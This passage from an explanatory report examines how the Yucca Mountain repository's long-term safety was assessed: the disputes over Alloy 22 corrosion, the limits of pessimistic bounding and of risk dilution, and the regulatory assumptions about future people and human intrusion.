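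The Board's view on validation was close to the critics'. It wrote that there is "no fully satisfactory way" to validate the results over such long periods, and that performance assessment alone may never be able to show with confidence that a repository is safe.

### A century of experience with protective films

The Board's most detailed example was the metal around the waste. Each package would have a 2-centimetre-thick outer shell of Alloy 22, a mixture of nickel, chromium, molybdenum and tungsten. The alloy's resistance depends on an extremely thin film that forms quickly on its surface and greatly slows corrosion.

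DOE calculated that corrosion would take at least 10,000 years to get through the shell, and perhaps more than a million. A 2-centimetre shell lasts 10,000 years only if it loses no more than 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a year on average. But people have used Alloy 22 and similar alloys for only a few decades, and metals protected by such films for about a century. DOE was therefore extrapolating to at least 100 times the length of this experience. It was studying metallic meteorites and josephinite, a rock with metallic components, as possible analogues, but had not confirmed that either was suitable. DOE therefore had to rely on theory, which the Board considered "still very limited".

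Heat made the problem worse. In DOE's design, the surfaces of the packages could reach 165°C and would stay above boiling for 1,000 to 2,000 years. DOE had extensive corrosion data up to 90°C, very little between 90 and 120°C, and essentially none above 120°C. DOE's own research indicated that there could be liquid on the packages even at 165°C, because some salts absorb moisture from the air until they dissolve in it, a process called deliquescence.

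The Board wanted DOE to fully compare its design with a cooler one, in which the packages would never exceed about 85°C. Its members thought a minimum package life of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of years under mild conditions was "not out of the question", provided that further research turned up no major surprises.

DOE later defended the hot design by arguing that its performance assessment gave similar ranges of uncertainty for both designs. In November the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) called this reasoning circular. DOE's modellers had assumed that no liquid water exists above 120°C and that corrosion models for low temperatures also work at high ones. They had left out much of the extra uncertainty that heat brings, so it could not appear in the results.

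### The dispute over crevice corrosion

Crevice corrosion starts in tight gaps, such as a joint or the space under a speck of dust. The liquid in the gap runs short of the oxygen or other oxidizer that maintains the metal's protective film. Metal begins to dissolve, chloride moves in from outside, and the liquid becomes acidic and destroys more of the film. The process can then sustain itself and penetrate the metal quickly while the surrounding surface stays intact.

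In early 2003, scientists working for DOE and the NRC showed the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board new test results. On 21 October, the Board wrote to DOE that crevice corrosion was likely to begin during roughly the first thousand years after closure, and that the high temperatures "will result in perforation of the waste packages". It advised DOE not to use the performance assessment to dismiss the problem. The letter is in the Board's *2003 Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy*.

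Margaret Chu, who ran DOE's waste programme, replied within a week that the data did not support "such definitive conclusions" (Las Vegas Sun, 2003). She argued that the results depended on "extreme and unlikely environmental conditions" and that the Board had not said where in the repository it expected them.

In November the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2003) set out its reasoning in a technical report:

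1. While the tunnels are open, which may be for 50 years or longer, dust containing calcium and magnesium chloride settles on the packages.
2. After closure, the packages heat up to between 160 and 180°C and then slowly cool.
3. At about 160°C the air becomes humid enough for these salts to form a concentrated brine.
4. In tests with calcium chloride brine, crevice corrosion was virtually certain to start above a threshold temperature, which was no higher than about 140°C and possibly below 120°C.
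5. The packages therefore spend 100 to 200 years or more in the dangerous range, and corrosion that starts then probably continues after they have cooled.

DOE thought the brine would disappear too soon to do any harm. In its experiments, the brine had turned into a harmless solid and an acid gas within about 20 hours. The Board objected that the apparatus swept the gas away, whereas a crevice might trap it, and that the metal samples had no crevices. DOE also expected nitrate in the dust to inhibit the corrosion, but its own data suggested nitrate might not work above 140°C.

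DOE calculated that all the available chloride could remove less than 1 millimetre of the shell, or 5 percent of its thickness, assuming the damage was spread evenly. The Board replied that the same chloride would be enough to penetrate almost all the packages if it attacked small spots.

In July 2004 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2004) reversed its conclusion because further DOE research made it seem unlikely that the dust would contain much calcium chloride. DOE's contractors had spent several years testing the metal in a brine that the mountain's chemistry rules out. The Board thought this showed how closely geochemists and corrosion scientists need to work together.

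So Chu was right that the conditions were unlikely, although DOE needed new research to show it. The Board had used too strong a word in "will", because its members had assumed that DOE's test conditions matched those in the repository. The Sandia scientists had warned in 1991 against testing under irrelevant conditions.

A similar question soon came up about other salts. DOE found that mixtures of sodium and potassium chlorides and nitrates, which the dust probably does contain, can form brines at 200°C or more. In September 2006 the Board held a workshop for specialists from DOE, the NRC, Nevada and the power industry's research institute. They seemed to agree that such brines could form, but to disagree about whether corrosion would start or get through the shell.

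The experimental results conflicted. In one set of tests, at 160 and 220°C, localized corrosion began even with seven times as much nitrate as chloride. In another, at 150 to 180°C, no localized corrosion appeared, but the whole surface corroded at about 1 to 10 micrometres a year. At 10 micrometres a year, corrosion would remove a centimetre of metal, half the shell's thickness, in a thousand years, though the packages would not stay that hot for so long.

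DOE planned to leave corrosion by these dust brines out of its assessment, although it included localized corrosion by water dripping into the tunnels. Garrick (2007), chairman of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, found this inconsistency "puzzling" and wrote that including the dust brines would make the assessment more complete and credible, even if they hardly affected the dose. In July the Board (2007) added that the protective nitrate might not last, since dust from a heated test tunnel seemed to have lost some of its nitrate.

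Sproat (2007), who by then ran DOE's waste programme, answered that dripping water keeps bringing fresh chloride, while the dust holds a small, fixed amount. DOE estimated that the brine would form a layer at most 18 micrometres thick. It attributed the low nitrate in the test tunnel to local materials, such as the concrete lining. Sproat conceded that experiments had given conflicting results on which acid gas would escape from the brine first, which affects how much nitrate remains, but considered DOE's understanding adequate. DOE kept the exclusion in its 2008 licence application.

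A limit on the amount of chloride is a better argument than an extrapolated corrosion rate because it does not weaken as the period gets longer, but it applies only to corrosion by dust. For the rest of the 10,000 years, DOE still depended on a film that people had observed for about a century.

### Evidence from outside the assessment

The Board asked DOE for evidence independent of the performance assessment, because such evidence would not share the assessment's limitations. One example is radiocarbon dating, which gives ages of about 6,000 to 10,000 years for groundwater some 20 km south of the mountain. DOE had calculated that about 10 percent of the radionuclides that don't stick to rock would travel from the repository to a boundary 18 km away within 2,000 years, and 90 percent within 30,000. The Board considered these estimates credible.

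This is only a rough check. A radiocarbon age is an average, so it can't show how fast the fastest water moves. The check also doesn't apply to plutonium, which can travel quickly on tiny particles called colloids, as it apparently has at the Nevada nuclear test site. By DOE's figures, some radionuclides would cover the 18 km well within 10,000 years if the packages failed early, which helps explain why the metal mattered so much.

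The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board also urged DOE to keep studying Peña Blanca, a uranium deposit in northern Mexico. The uranium there lies in cracked volcanic rock above the water table in a dry climate, as the waste at Yucca Mountain would, so scientists could use the site to test several of DOE's models.

The Board also made a request about the barriers. In 2000 DOE's main contractor had weakened or removed one barrier at a time from the full model, and the calculated dose exceeded the limit only when the packages failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the barriers back each other up. If the packages in the model release nothing for 10,000 years, removing the rock makes no difference to the dose in that period, however good or bad the rock is.

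The Board therefore wanted DOE to work in the other direction, starting with unprotected waste and adding one barrier at a time. Adding only the rock, for instance, would show how much protection the rock provides by itself. DOE had done such an analysis by September 2002, and the Board thought it useful despite some limitations.

A year later, DOE presented simplified calculations of the dose if the packages failed. Duquette (2004), answering questions from Congress on the Board's behalf, reported that the dose exceeded the limit under one set of assumptions and stayed below it under another. Whether the other barriers could make up for the loss of the packages therefore depended on which assumptions were right.

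In June 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) had urged DOE to use its performance confirmation programme to challenge such assumptions, and to plan how it would change course if they proved wrong. That January it had suggested preparing a strategy for stopping the project. The Board's advice comes closer than the NRC and Swedish white paper to setting out in advance what should happen after a failed test.

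### What other reviewers concluded

The Total System Performance Assessment Peer Review Panel (1999), a group of six specialists, had been harsher about an earlier version of the assessment. Congress had asked DOE to describe the "probable behavior" of the repository. The panel thought it unlikely that the assessment did so, and added that the task "may be beyond the analytical capabilities of any scientific and engineering team" because the repository was too complex and nobody could collect enough data in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.

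But some of the faults were avoidable. The panel accepted that nobody can test the whole model, but found no convincing tests of the component models even where DOE could have run them. It also told DOE to take measurements where it could, rather than turn first to expert opinion. Like the Board, the panel took no view on whether the repository was acceptable. It pointed out that a licence application, unlike the assessment, would aim to show with reasonable assurance that the repository would meet the limits.

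Rodney Ewing, a member of the panel, also reviewed the assessment of WIPP, according to his *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. In 1999 he and Konikow debated two supporters of performance assessment, Tierney and Rechard, in a published dialogue. Ewing and Konikow agreed that the method helps scientists organise their research. But they argued that uncertainty about the concepts can be so great that the results are trustworthy only over short periods, which defeats the method's purpose. Tierney and Rechard replied that performance assessment is an engineering analysis meant to inform a decision, and that its aims differ from those of a scientific study.

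In *Science* in April 2002, Ewing and the geologist Allison Macfarlane argued that the project should not go ahead until scientists had dealt with the open questions. Macfarlane also traced the project's turn to engineered solutions in her article on geology and policy. In its letter, the Board found that DOE's estimates relied heavily on the engineered barriers, which supports part of this account. Under the NRC and Swedish staff's rule, relying so heavily on the metal called for equally strong evidence about it.

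At DOE's request, ten specialists reviewed the December 2000 version of the assessment and reached a more favourable verdict. *An International Peer Review of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-SR*, published in 2002 by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the method "soundly based". It judged the method adequate to support a statement that the repository would probably comply for 10,000 years, and therefore adequate for the decision on the site.

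The reviewers also criticized DOE for concentrating more on meeting the numerical limit than on showing that it understood the repository. They wanted more attention to the geological barriers and a broader safety case. They also found that some calculations DOE had extended beyond 10,000 years were less reliable, because DOE had chosen which processes to include with only the first 10,000 years in mind.

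The reviewers' main concern about the statistics was "risk dilution", in which ignorance lowers the calculated risk. Suppose people near a repository will receive 30 millirem a year for a single 1,000-year period during the first 10,000 years, but nobody knows which period. If analysts spread the timing evenly across their simulation runs, only a tenth of the runs give a dose in any particular year, so the mean is 3 millirem. The repository meets a limit of 15 millirem on the mean, even though every run includes 1,000 years at twice that limit. If scientists discovered the timing, the peak of the mean would rise to 30 millirem. The reviewers recommended that DOE find out how much risk dilution had lowered its own results.

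### The licence review and the earlier verdicts

NRC staff reviewed the version DOE submitted with its 2008 application. In October 2014 they published the volume of their safety evaluation on the period after closure, and found that DOE had met the requirements, including the dose limits. Macfarlane chaired the NRC at the time, but the staff made the findings. When the staff finished the evaluation in January 2015, they recommended not authorising construction yet, partly because DOE had not secured the land and water rights it needed.

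The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had developed its own performance assessment code to help review the application, so the staff did not have to rely only on DOE's calculations. Eight outside scientists and engineers had examined an earlier version of the code.

| Reviewer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total System Performance Assessment Peer Review Panel, 1999 | Does the assessment describe the repository's probable behaviour? | Unlikely |
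| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, 2001–02 | Is the approach adequate for the decision on the site? | Yes, for a 10,000-year period |
| Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, January 2002 | How strong is the technical basis for the estimates? | Weak to moderate |
| NRC staff, 2014–15 | Is there a reasonable expectation that the repository will meet the limits after closure? | Yes |

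The international team and the Board reviewed much of the same work and reported within weeks of each other. Their conclusions differed partly because the international team had about four months and concentrated on the overall method, while the Board had followed the project for over a decade and examined the individual models and their data. A sound method can still produce poorly supported numbers if the data are limited. Both agreed that understanding the repository matters about as much as showing that it complies with the rules.

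The staff's later approval doesn't show that the Board was wrong in 2002. DOE had collected six more years of data by the time it applied, and the staff asked only whether the doses would stay under a limit. DOE's highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years was about one-sixtieth of that limit, which left room for large errors.

But that margin comes from the same models whose basis the Board had questioned. It offers protection only if no omission or error in the models could raise the dose by more than a factor of 60. In the dispute over Alloy 22, the experts could not use the performance assessment to decide whether they could safely leave out a process, so they had to judge this themselves with few relevant data.

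## Pessimistic bounds in place of realistic prediction

Analysts who can't predict a dose accurately can try to overstate it instead. In a bounding calculation they deliberately choose pessimistic assumptions, such as more water or faster corrosion, so that the calculated dose should be higher than any dose people will really receive. The reasoning goes:

1. The real dose will be no higher than the calculated dose.
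2. The calculated dose is within the limit.
3. So the real dose will be within the limit.

If both premises are true, nobody needs an accurate prediction. The model can be false, and its builders can know that it is false, as long as it is wrong in the safe direction. In their 1999 paper, NRC and Swedish staff listed bounding analyses among the ways a developer might treat uncertainty. They added that regulators must satisfy themselves that the developer's analyses are "sufficiently conservative". (People in this field say "conservative" for pessimistic.)

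Anyone can check the second premise by comparing two numbers, so the argument depends on the first. Analysts usually defend it by saying that each of their assumptions is pessimistic. That makes the final dose pessimistic only under three conditions:

- Every assumed value is at least as bad as the real one.
- Making any one input worse never lowers the calculated dose, whatever values the other inputs have.
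- The model leaves out nothing that would raise the dose.

The bounding argument works only if each assumption is pessimistic for the whole system. This second condition is easy to overlook because an expert on one part of the repository naturally thinks about what is pessimistic for that part.

### When more water means a lower dose

Suppose the waste releases 1 gram of a radionuclide a year, however much water passes through the repository. With 100 cubic metres of water a year, each cubic metre carries 10 milligrams. A hydrologist who is unsure of the flow assumes 1,000 cubic metres to be cautious. This lowers the calculated concentration to 1 milligram per cubic metre, and the calculated dose to anyone who drinks the water falls to a tenth.

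Suppose instead that the water always dissolves the radionuclide up to a fixed concentration. Ten times as much water then carries out ten times as much radionuclide. If it all mixes into a large aquifer whose own flow hardly changes, the dose at the well is about ten times higher. The hydrologist's assumption is optimistic in the first case and pessimistic in the second, and only a chemist can determine which case applies.

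The most harmful value of a parameter sometimes lies in the middle of its range. In the crevice corrosion scenario that the technical review board put forward in 2003 and later withdrew, packages at intermediate temperatures were at risk, because the hottest were too dry to corrode and the coolest were not hot enough. An analyst who assumed the highest temperature throughout would have missed that risk.

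The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste, four specialists who advised the NRC's commissioners, found problems of this kind in DOE's December 2000 assessment. The NRC published the committee's letters in August 2002. DOE said that where it could not justify a range of values from the available information, it chose a "deliberately conservative" one. The committee answered in September 2001 that this may be suitable for linear systems with independent processes. But heat, water and chemistry affect one another near the waste, and deciding what is conservative there is "neither intuitive nor straightforward".

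In one of the committee's examples, DOE's chemistry model assumed that a failed package was full of water, although the vast majority would contain only a thin film. The committee wrote that this treatment was not necessarily conservative. DOE's separate model of how radionuclides leave the package did seem very conservative, and the committee thought it might help explain the high doses that analysts calculated when they left out the packages. If so, pessimism about the waste had made the rock look like a poorer barrier than it is, and people might wrongly conclude that only the metal packages protected them.

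In July 2001 DOE replaced some of its simplified and bounding models with more detailed ones. The calculated doses for the distant future fell significantly for an undisturbed repository but rose for one disrupted by events such as volcanic activity. If the earlier models had all been pessimistic, greater realism should have lowered the doses in both cases. The earlier calculation therefore can't have been a reliable bound for the disruptive case, even if, as DOE said, the changes had essentially no effect on how the doses compared with the limit.

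### How ignorance can lower the calculated risk

An analyst who doesn't know a number can also try to be cautious by giving it a very wide range. This can lower the calculated risk, an effect called risk dilution that the international reviewers had raised with DOE. Bolado Lavin (2006), in *Risk Dilution in a HLW Repository Risk Assessment*, gives two causes. Analysts may misjudge how uncertain an input is, or they may mishandle random events that have a large effect for a short time or in a small area.

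The size of the effect depends on how little the analysts know. Take a dose of 10 units a year that lasts 1,000 years and is equally likely to start at any time in a 10,000-year period. Then

highest expected dose = 10 × (1,000 ÷ 10,000) = 1 unit a year

If the start could fall anywhere in 100,000 years, the answer is 0.1.

| Period in which the dose might start | Highest expected dose in any year | Average of the highest dose in each simulation |
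|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years or less | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 years | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 years | 0.1 | 10 |

With a limit of 3 units, the site fails if analysts know the start to within 2,000 years and passes if they know it only to within 10,000. Knowing less makes the site look safer, even though the rock and the harm are the same. The expected dose, added up over all the years, is 10,000 units in every row.

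The NRC compares its limit with the middle column, known as the "peak of the mean". Mohanty and Codell (2004), in *Ramifications of Risk Measures in Implementing Quantitative Performance Assessment*, report that the NRC chose this measure because it more correctly represents the risk to an exposed individual. This is a reasonable defence because, as far as anyone can tell today, a person living in the year 7000 has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving 10 units a year, an expected dose of 1. The last column, the "mean of the peaks", combines doses from different centuries, so no single person faces that risk.

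But a regulator may also want to ensure that no generation receives more than the limit, and in this example the people of some 1,000-year period certainly will. The mean of the peaks shows this, but the peak of the mean does not. *Effect of Compliance Period on Performance Assessment Risk Metrics* (Rice and Walton, 2005) compares both measures with a third, the total release. Reporting the first two side by side would at least show readers how much dilution there was.

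In *Formulation and Presentation of Risk Assessments to Address Risk Targets*, a report for the Swedish regulators, Wilmot (2002) works through a more extreme case. A single canister fails at a random time within 100,000 years and briefly gives people 1 millisievert (100 millirem) a year. The analysts run 1,000 simulations and calculate the dose every 100 years. The failure falls at a different step in each simulation, so the mean dose is a thousandth of the real peak. Sweden's risk limit corresponds to a dose of about 0.014 millisieverts a year, so the mean is about a fourteenth of the limit even though the real peak is about 70 times the limit.

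Wilmot considers such an extreme case unlikely in a real assessment. The effect also depends on how long the dose lasts. If packages leak steadily for 50,000 years, a 10,000-year uncertainty about when the leak starts causes no dilution, because every simulation includes a long period when the leak is under way. Slow corrosion of thousands of packages would probably resemble this steady leak more than a single sudden failure.

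Wilmot considers averaging appropriate when a harmful event happens in only some of the simulated futures, but misleading when it happens in nearly all of them at different times. Taking the highest dose from any simulation at each time would overcorrect, because it would make it look as if the canister leaks for the whole 100,000 years. Wilmot suggests running separate calculations for uncertain dates and showing the result of every simulation as well as the mean.

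Analysts can cause dilution without any random event. If good evidence shows that a dose will start within a particular 2,000-year period, and an analyst widens that period to 10,000 years out of caution, the highest expected dose falls from 5 to 1. Mohanty and Codell explored this with the NRC's model of Yucca Mountain, in which 330 inputs varied between simulations.

A regulator does not have to base its decision on the mean alone. The introduction to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004) points out that no nuclear power plant has ever received a licence based solely on a probabilistic assessment.

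### The worst accident was not the main risk

The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste set out its general objection in *Total System Performance Assessment and Conservatism*, a letter of 17 January 2002 to the NRC's chairman. It contrasted two ways of assessing a repository. In an "evidence-supported" analysis, analysts replace assumptions with evidence wherever they can and support the remaining assumptions with the best available science. In an "assumption-based" analysis, they rely on arbitrary assumptions, sometimes calling them conservative, and so avoid working out the realistic risk. The committee thought DOE had relied too much on assumption-based analysis.

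Its main example came from nuclear reactors. The industry had once assumed that a large break in a reactor's cooling system conservatively represented accident risk. When engineers later estimated the risks of many kinds of accident, they found that smaller breaks, losses of outside electricity, other operating disturbances, fires and earthquakes contributed the most.

The committee conceded that the old approach had produced a very safe industry. So designing for a severe accident protected people, even though engineers learned little from it about which accidents were most likely to cause harm. Risk depends on how often accidents happen and how bad they are, and the large break was a pessimistic choice only in its severity. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using a supposed worst case to estimate risk than against using one to design a plant.

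The committee agreed that a regulator's decision should be conservative. But it wanted the regulator to start from a realistic estimate of the risk, including the uncertainty, and then require a safety margin. Everyone could then see how large the margin was, which is impossible when pessimistic assumptions are scattered through dozens of models. The committee added that unneeded pessimism can waste money and expose workers to more radiation.

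A week later, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board similarly wrote that the true level of conservatism is unclear when analysts use conservative assumptions inconsistently, alongside realistic and optimistic ones. This was the letter in which the Board rated DOE's technical basis "weak to moderate".

Combining pessimistic assumptions can make it unclear how pessimistic the result is, or whether it is pessimistic at all. Suppose a dose is the product of three factors. The analysts make two of them ten times too high and unknowingly make the third 200 times too low. The calculated dose is then 100 ÷ 200, or half the real one, even though most of the assumptions were pessimistic. Analysts can just as easily overestimate the dose by a wide margin. If three independent inputs each have only a 5 percent chance of being worse than assumed, the chance that all three are worse is about 1 in 8,000.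 So even when the calculated dose is well below the limit, the real dose could be much lower still, or not below the limit at all.

The committee wrote its January letter partly in response to replies from William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, to its letters of the previous year. The committee and the NRC's staff agreed at least on simple bounds. In another letter, dated 14 January 2002 and also in the NRC collection, about safety analyses for nuclear fuel plants, the committee accepted the staff's view that a simple bounding analysis is the best course if it can remove a concern and people can defend it. By contrast, the DOE assessment it complained about was very complex and had many pessimistic parts. In March 2003 the committee held a two-day meeting to compare the assumptions in the NRC's and DOE's assessments, according to the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory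 Committee on Nuclear Waste Working Group* (2004).

DOE was already changing its approach. The Review Board judged the July 2001 models a considerable improvement, although some results still changed substantially with each new version of the assessment. In November 2001 a DOE contractor recommended using realistic models with their full range of uncertainty, giving a technical basis for every estimate of uncertainty, and defining "bounds" and "conservatism" consistently.

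The committee's advice is difficult to follow because a realistic analysis needs evidence, and analysts often use bounds because they don't have it. If they replace a pessimistic value with a very wide range, they risk diluting the result. In the letter on fuel plants, the committee argued that when uncertainty is large, "that is the meaningful result" of the assessment. This is right if decision-makers see the uncertainty, but a regulator who compares only the mean with a limit may not.

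### When different models agree

Philosophers call a result "robust" when several different models share it. If models with different simplifications all give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications. None of the models has to be pessimistic. Bounding is a separate argument that can rest on a single model, as long as that model is wrong in the safe direction.

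The value of robustness depends on how much the models differ. Suppose that each of five models has a 20 percent chance of understating the dose. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five understate it is about 1 in 3,000. But suppose the models share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that all five would understate the dose if it were wrong. Then the chance that they all understate it is at least 10 percent, and adding a sixth model with the same assumption would not reduce it below that.

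Modellers have shared false assumptions. The HYDROCOIN teams did so about the salt dome, and DOE's analysts did so in 1991 when they gave both of their flow models the same low estimate of the total water.

An analyst who wants a bound can still use rival models by making an assumption more severe in each one and checking whether the dose always rises. In the earlier example, assuming more water would fail this check, because the dose rises in one model of the waste and falls in the other. If an assumption passes, that is useful evidence that it is pessimistic for the whole system, though all the models could still omit a process that would reverse the effect.

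### What a sound bound needs

Bounds work best when they rest on a physical limit. Suppose a repository contains so little of one radionuclide that a person who took in all of it in a single year, by the most harmful route, would receive 0.05 millirem. Nobody can take in more than the repository contains, so the dose from that radionuclide can't exceed 0.05 millirem in any year. That is 1/300 of the 15-millirem limit for Yucca Mountain's first 10,000 years.

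This holds whether the water flows through pores or cracks, and whether the packages last ten years or a million. It also doesn't depend on where future people live or what they eat, which regulators otherwise have to set by rule. Analysts can safely leave the radionuclide out of the detailed model once they have checked how much of it there is, how harmful it is, and whether other radionuclides will decay into it. They must also count these omissions, because 300 of them could add up to the whole limit.

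Analysts don't always use true limits in calculations they call bounding. In a 2002 letter about DOE's defence nuclear facilities, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that its staff had found several accident analyses whose inputs were neither bounding nor physically limiting, so the results did not represent the worst consequences of those accidents. The Board also encouraged DOE to consider the physical limits of real equipment, which would remove unneeded pessimism from other analyses.

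DOE's argument about dust on the waste packages relied on a true limit on how much chloride the dust could hold. But its estimate of the damage also relied on the optimistic assumption that corrosion would spread evenly instead of attacking small spots.

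## Fixed assumptions about future people and their surroundings

Calculated doses depend on how people live, except for bounds set by a physical limit. No study of rock or metal can show whether a family will be farming south of Yucca Mountain in the year 50,000, so regulators fixed people's habits by rule. The result is a stylized scenario, a future that the developer must assume but that nobody claims will happen.

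### Why regulators gave up forecasting people

Much of the reasoning comes from the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the National Academy of Sciences' advice to the EPA. The committee was much more confident about the site's geology than about its future inhabitants, and it found no scientific basis for forecasting societies. It pointed out that a century earlier, nobody could pump water from as deep as it lies at Yucca Mountain, and most Americans farmed and grew their own food. By 1995, only a few percent of workers farmed.

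The example also counts against assuming that habits stay the same. A regulator who assumed this in 1895 would have concluded that nobody could drink the water under the mountain, so nobody could receive a radiation dose from it.

Congress asked whether guards and other oversight could keep people from breaking into the repository, and whether scientists could predict the probability of a break-in over 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences answered no to both. Experience gives no reason to rely on institutions for more than a few centuries. Warning markers may last longer, but they could attract curious people who no longer know what the markers mean.

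Accidental intrusion is also hard to predict, even with records of how often people have drilled in the area. *Preventing Human Intrusion into a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (von Winterfeldt, 1994), a review for the committee, listed possible causes besides drilling, including unconventional mining and archaeological digs. The committee added that nobody knows which resources people will want, or whether they will still drill to find them.

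Modellers also had trouble with the biosphere, meaning the soil, water, plants and animals through which radionuclides reach people. In the Biospheric Model Validation Study, or BIOMOVS (1986–96), the organisers built test scenarios from independent measurements where these existed and compared the modelling teams' predictions with the data. Otherwise, they compared the predictions with one another.

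According to the NRC and Swedish staff, BIOMOVS gave fairly good grounds for confidence in near-term predictions for well-studied, short-lived radionuclides such as iodine-131. They described the uncertainty for long-lived radionuclides in the far future as "many orders of magnitude". With an uncertainty of just two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, either way, a calculated dose of 1 millirem could actually be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 millirem.

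Some of the disagreement came from the modelling teams, which produced large discrepancies by interpreting the same written scenario differently and choosing different parameter values. Modellers could answer more questions with more complex models, but these did not always reduce the uncertainty, because there were too few data from the sites.

A regulator can settle disagreement about what people eat by specifying a diet, but how much of a radionuclide their crops take up would still be uncertain.

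### The person at Amargosa Valley

The academy recommended protecting a "critical group", a small, fairly uniform group of people likely to receive the highest doses. The concept comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice many national regulators follow. Committee members disagreed about how to choose the group.

Most members preferred a statistical method described in an appendix titled *A Probabilistic Critical Group*. Analysts would map where people could farm, simulate many possible plumes of contaminated groundwater and many possible populations, and average the risk over the worst-affected groups.

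Thomas Pigford, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, dissented. He wanted DOE to calculate the dose to a subsistence farmer who gets all their drinking water from the most contaminated part of the aquifer and grows all their food with it. Projects in Sweden, Switzerland and elsewhere already did similar calculations. In *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995), the committee's chairman, Robert Fri, said the real issue was whether to assume that the farmer drills where contamination is highest. The majority chose not to assume this.

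Pigford also thought analysts could manipulate the statistical method to create an "illusion of safety", because they would choose the size of the areas over which they averaged doses. Suppose ten people near the plume each receive 20 millirem. If the analyst enlarges the area to include 90 more people who receive 1 millirem each, the average falls to 2.9 millirem, although nobody's dose has changed.

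The academy left this choice to the agency. The EPA (2001) took the report into consideration, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual-Protection Standard* contains its full definition. The person

- lives outside the controlled area around the repository, above the highest concentration of radionuclides in the plume;
- has the average diet and way of life of today's residents of Amargosa Valley, Nevada, which DOE must establish by surveys;
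- drinks 2 litres of water a day from wells at that location.

The NRC's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*, adds that the person is an adult whose body works as current science describes. It also requires DOE to calculate the average concentration of radionuclides in the well water using a yearly demand of 3,000 acre-feet, about 3.7 billion litres.

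The location is close to what Pigford wanted, but the diet differs because today's residents presumably buy much of their food from elsewhere. The location is also less severe than it sounds, because the averaging dilutes the most contaminated water with clean water before the person drinks it.

DOE must also assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for its licence. It can't, for example, reduce the calculated harm by assuming a future cure for cancer.

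### A single borehole through a waste package

The risk from intrusion is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm it does. The academy thought nobody could estimate the chance, so it recommended calculating only the harm from one specified intrusion. The EPA's general standard for repositories, by contrast, required developers to assess how often people would intrude.

The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain begins with the timing. DOE must find the earliest date at which a waste package would have degraded so much that drillers could go through it without noticing. It must then assume that:

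1. People looking for groundwater drill one hole through a degraded package and down to the aquifer, using methods common in the region today.
2. They do not seal the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually alter it.
3. No solid waste falls down the hole, so the calculation covers only radionuclides that water carries to the aquifer.
4. No unlikely natural event adds to the release.

The resulting dose to the defined person must stay within the same limits as for an undisturbed repository. The calculation leaves out the drillers and any waste they bring to the surface. This is somewhat reasonable, because spent fuel is dangerous to handle whatever rock it came from, so the drillers' dose would be of little use in judging the site. The test is meant to show whether one carelessly drilled hole would ruin the repository's ability to contain the rest of its waste.

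The academy had suggested a slightly different time for the drilling, when some canisters have failed but their contents have not yet reached the groundwater. The calculation would then mainly show how much harm the new shortcut to the groundwater does. The NRC's rule fixes what the drillers do, but the date of the drilling depends on how long the packages last, so DOE has to get it from a corrosion model.

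In an early calculation, DOE estimated that the first unnoticed intrusion would occur at 30,000 years or later and result in a dose of about 0.002 millirem, one fifty-thousandth of the limit for that period. The academy thought the effects of several boreholes would usually simply add together, so by this estimate it would take about 50,000 boreholes to reach the limit. But if the packages degraded within 10,000 years, the stricter limit of 15 millirem would apply, and less of the waste would have decayed.

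### Reference biospheres and international advice on intrusion

In the mid-1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency started a follow-up to BIOMOVS called BIOMASS, short for Biosphere Modelling and Assessment. Participants developed "reference biospheres", standard sets of assumptions about surroundings and habits that let different teams calculate doses on the same basis. Analysts first state the purpose of the assessment, then describe the surroundings, identify who could be exposed, and build the model.

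The project's final report, published in 2003, works through several examples. In the simplest, people drink from a contaminated well and nothing else about their surroundings matters. In another, farmers irrigate their crops from the well, and in a third, contaminated groundwater seeps naturally into several habitats.

A reference biosphere is a bit like the standard driving cycle that regulators use to measure cars' fuel consumption. Hardly anybody drives exactly that way, but the results let buyers compare cars. Both have the same weakness, since designers can tailor a car or a repository to do well on the test.

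The ICRP's Publication 81 (1998) took much the same view of intrusion as the academy. It said that because nobody can predict the probability of an intrusion, developers should calculate the consequences of one or more plausible stylized intrusions. The commission suggested comparing the doses to people living nearby with two reference values. Below about 1,000 millirem a year, measures to reduce the dose are unlikely to be justified, and above about 10,000 they are almost always justified. If an intrusion could cause doses above the higher value, the developer should make reasonable efforts to design the repository so that intrusion is less likely or does less harm.

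The limits for the Yucca Mountain borehole are 10 to 67 times lower than the commission's smaller value. But the calculated dose also depends on the details of the assumed intrusion, so the lower limits don't by themselves make the American test stricter.

### What a conditional dose says

A dose calculated from fixed assumptions is a conditional statement, such as "if someone lived like this in the year 50,000, they would receive 2 millirem a year". The statement isn't refuted if people turn out to live differently. It could still be false if the packages leak faster than the models predict, so the models of metal and groundwater are still open to criticism.

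The word "would" matters because a statement about the defined person's dose is useful only if it describes what would happen to such a person, whether or not one exists. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On that reading, if nobody in the year 50,000 lived as the rule describes, the statement would be true whether it gave a dose of 2 millirem or 2,000.

If DOE calculates a dose of 2 millirem for the defined person, and a real family later receives 20 only because its habits are different, the models of the repository were still right.

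| Statement | Does the family's dose refute it? | What else could refute it |
|---|---|---|
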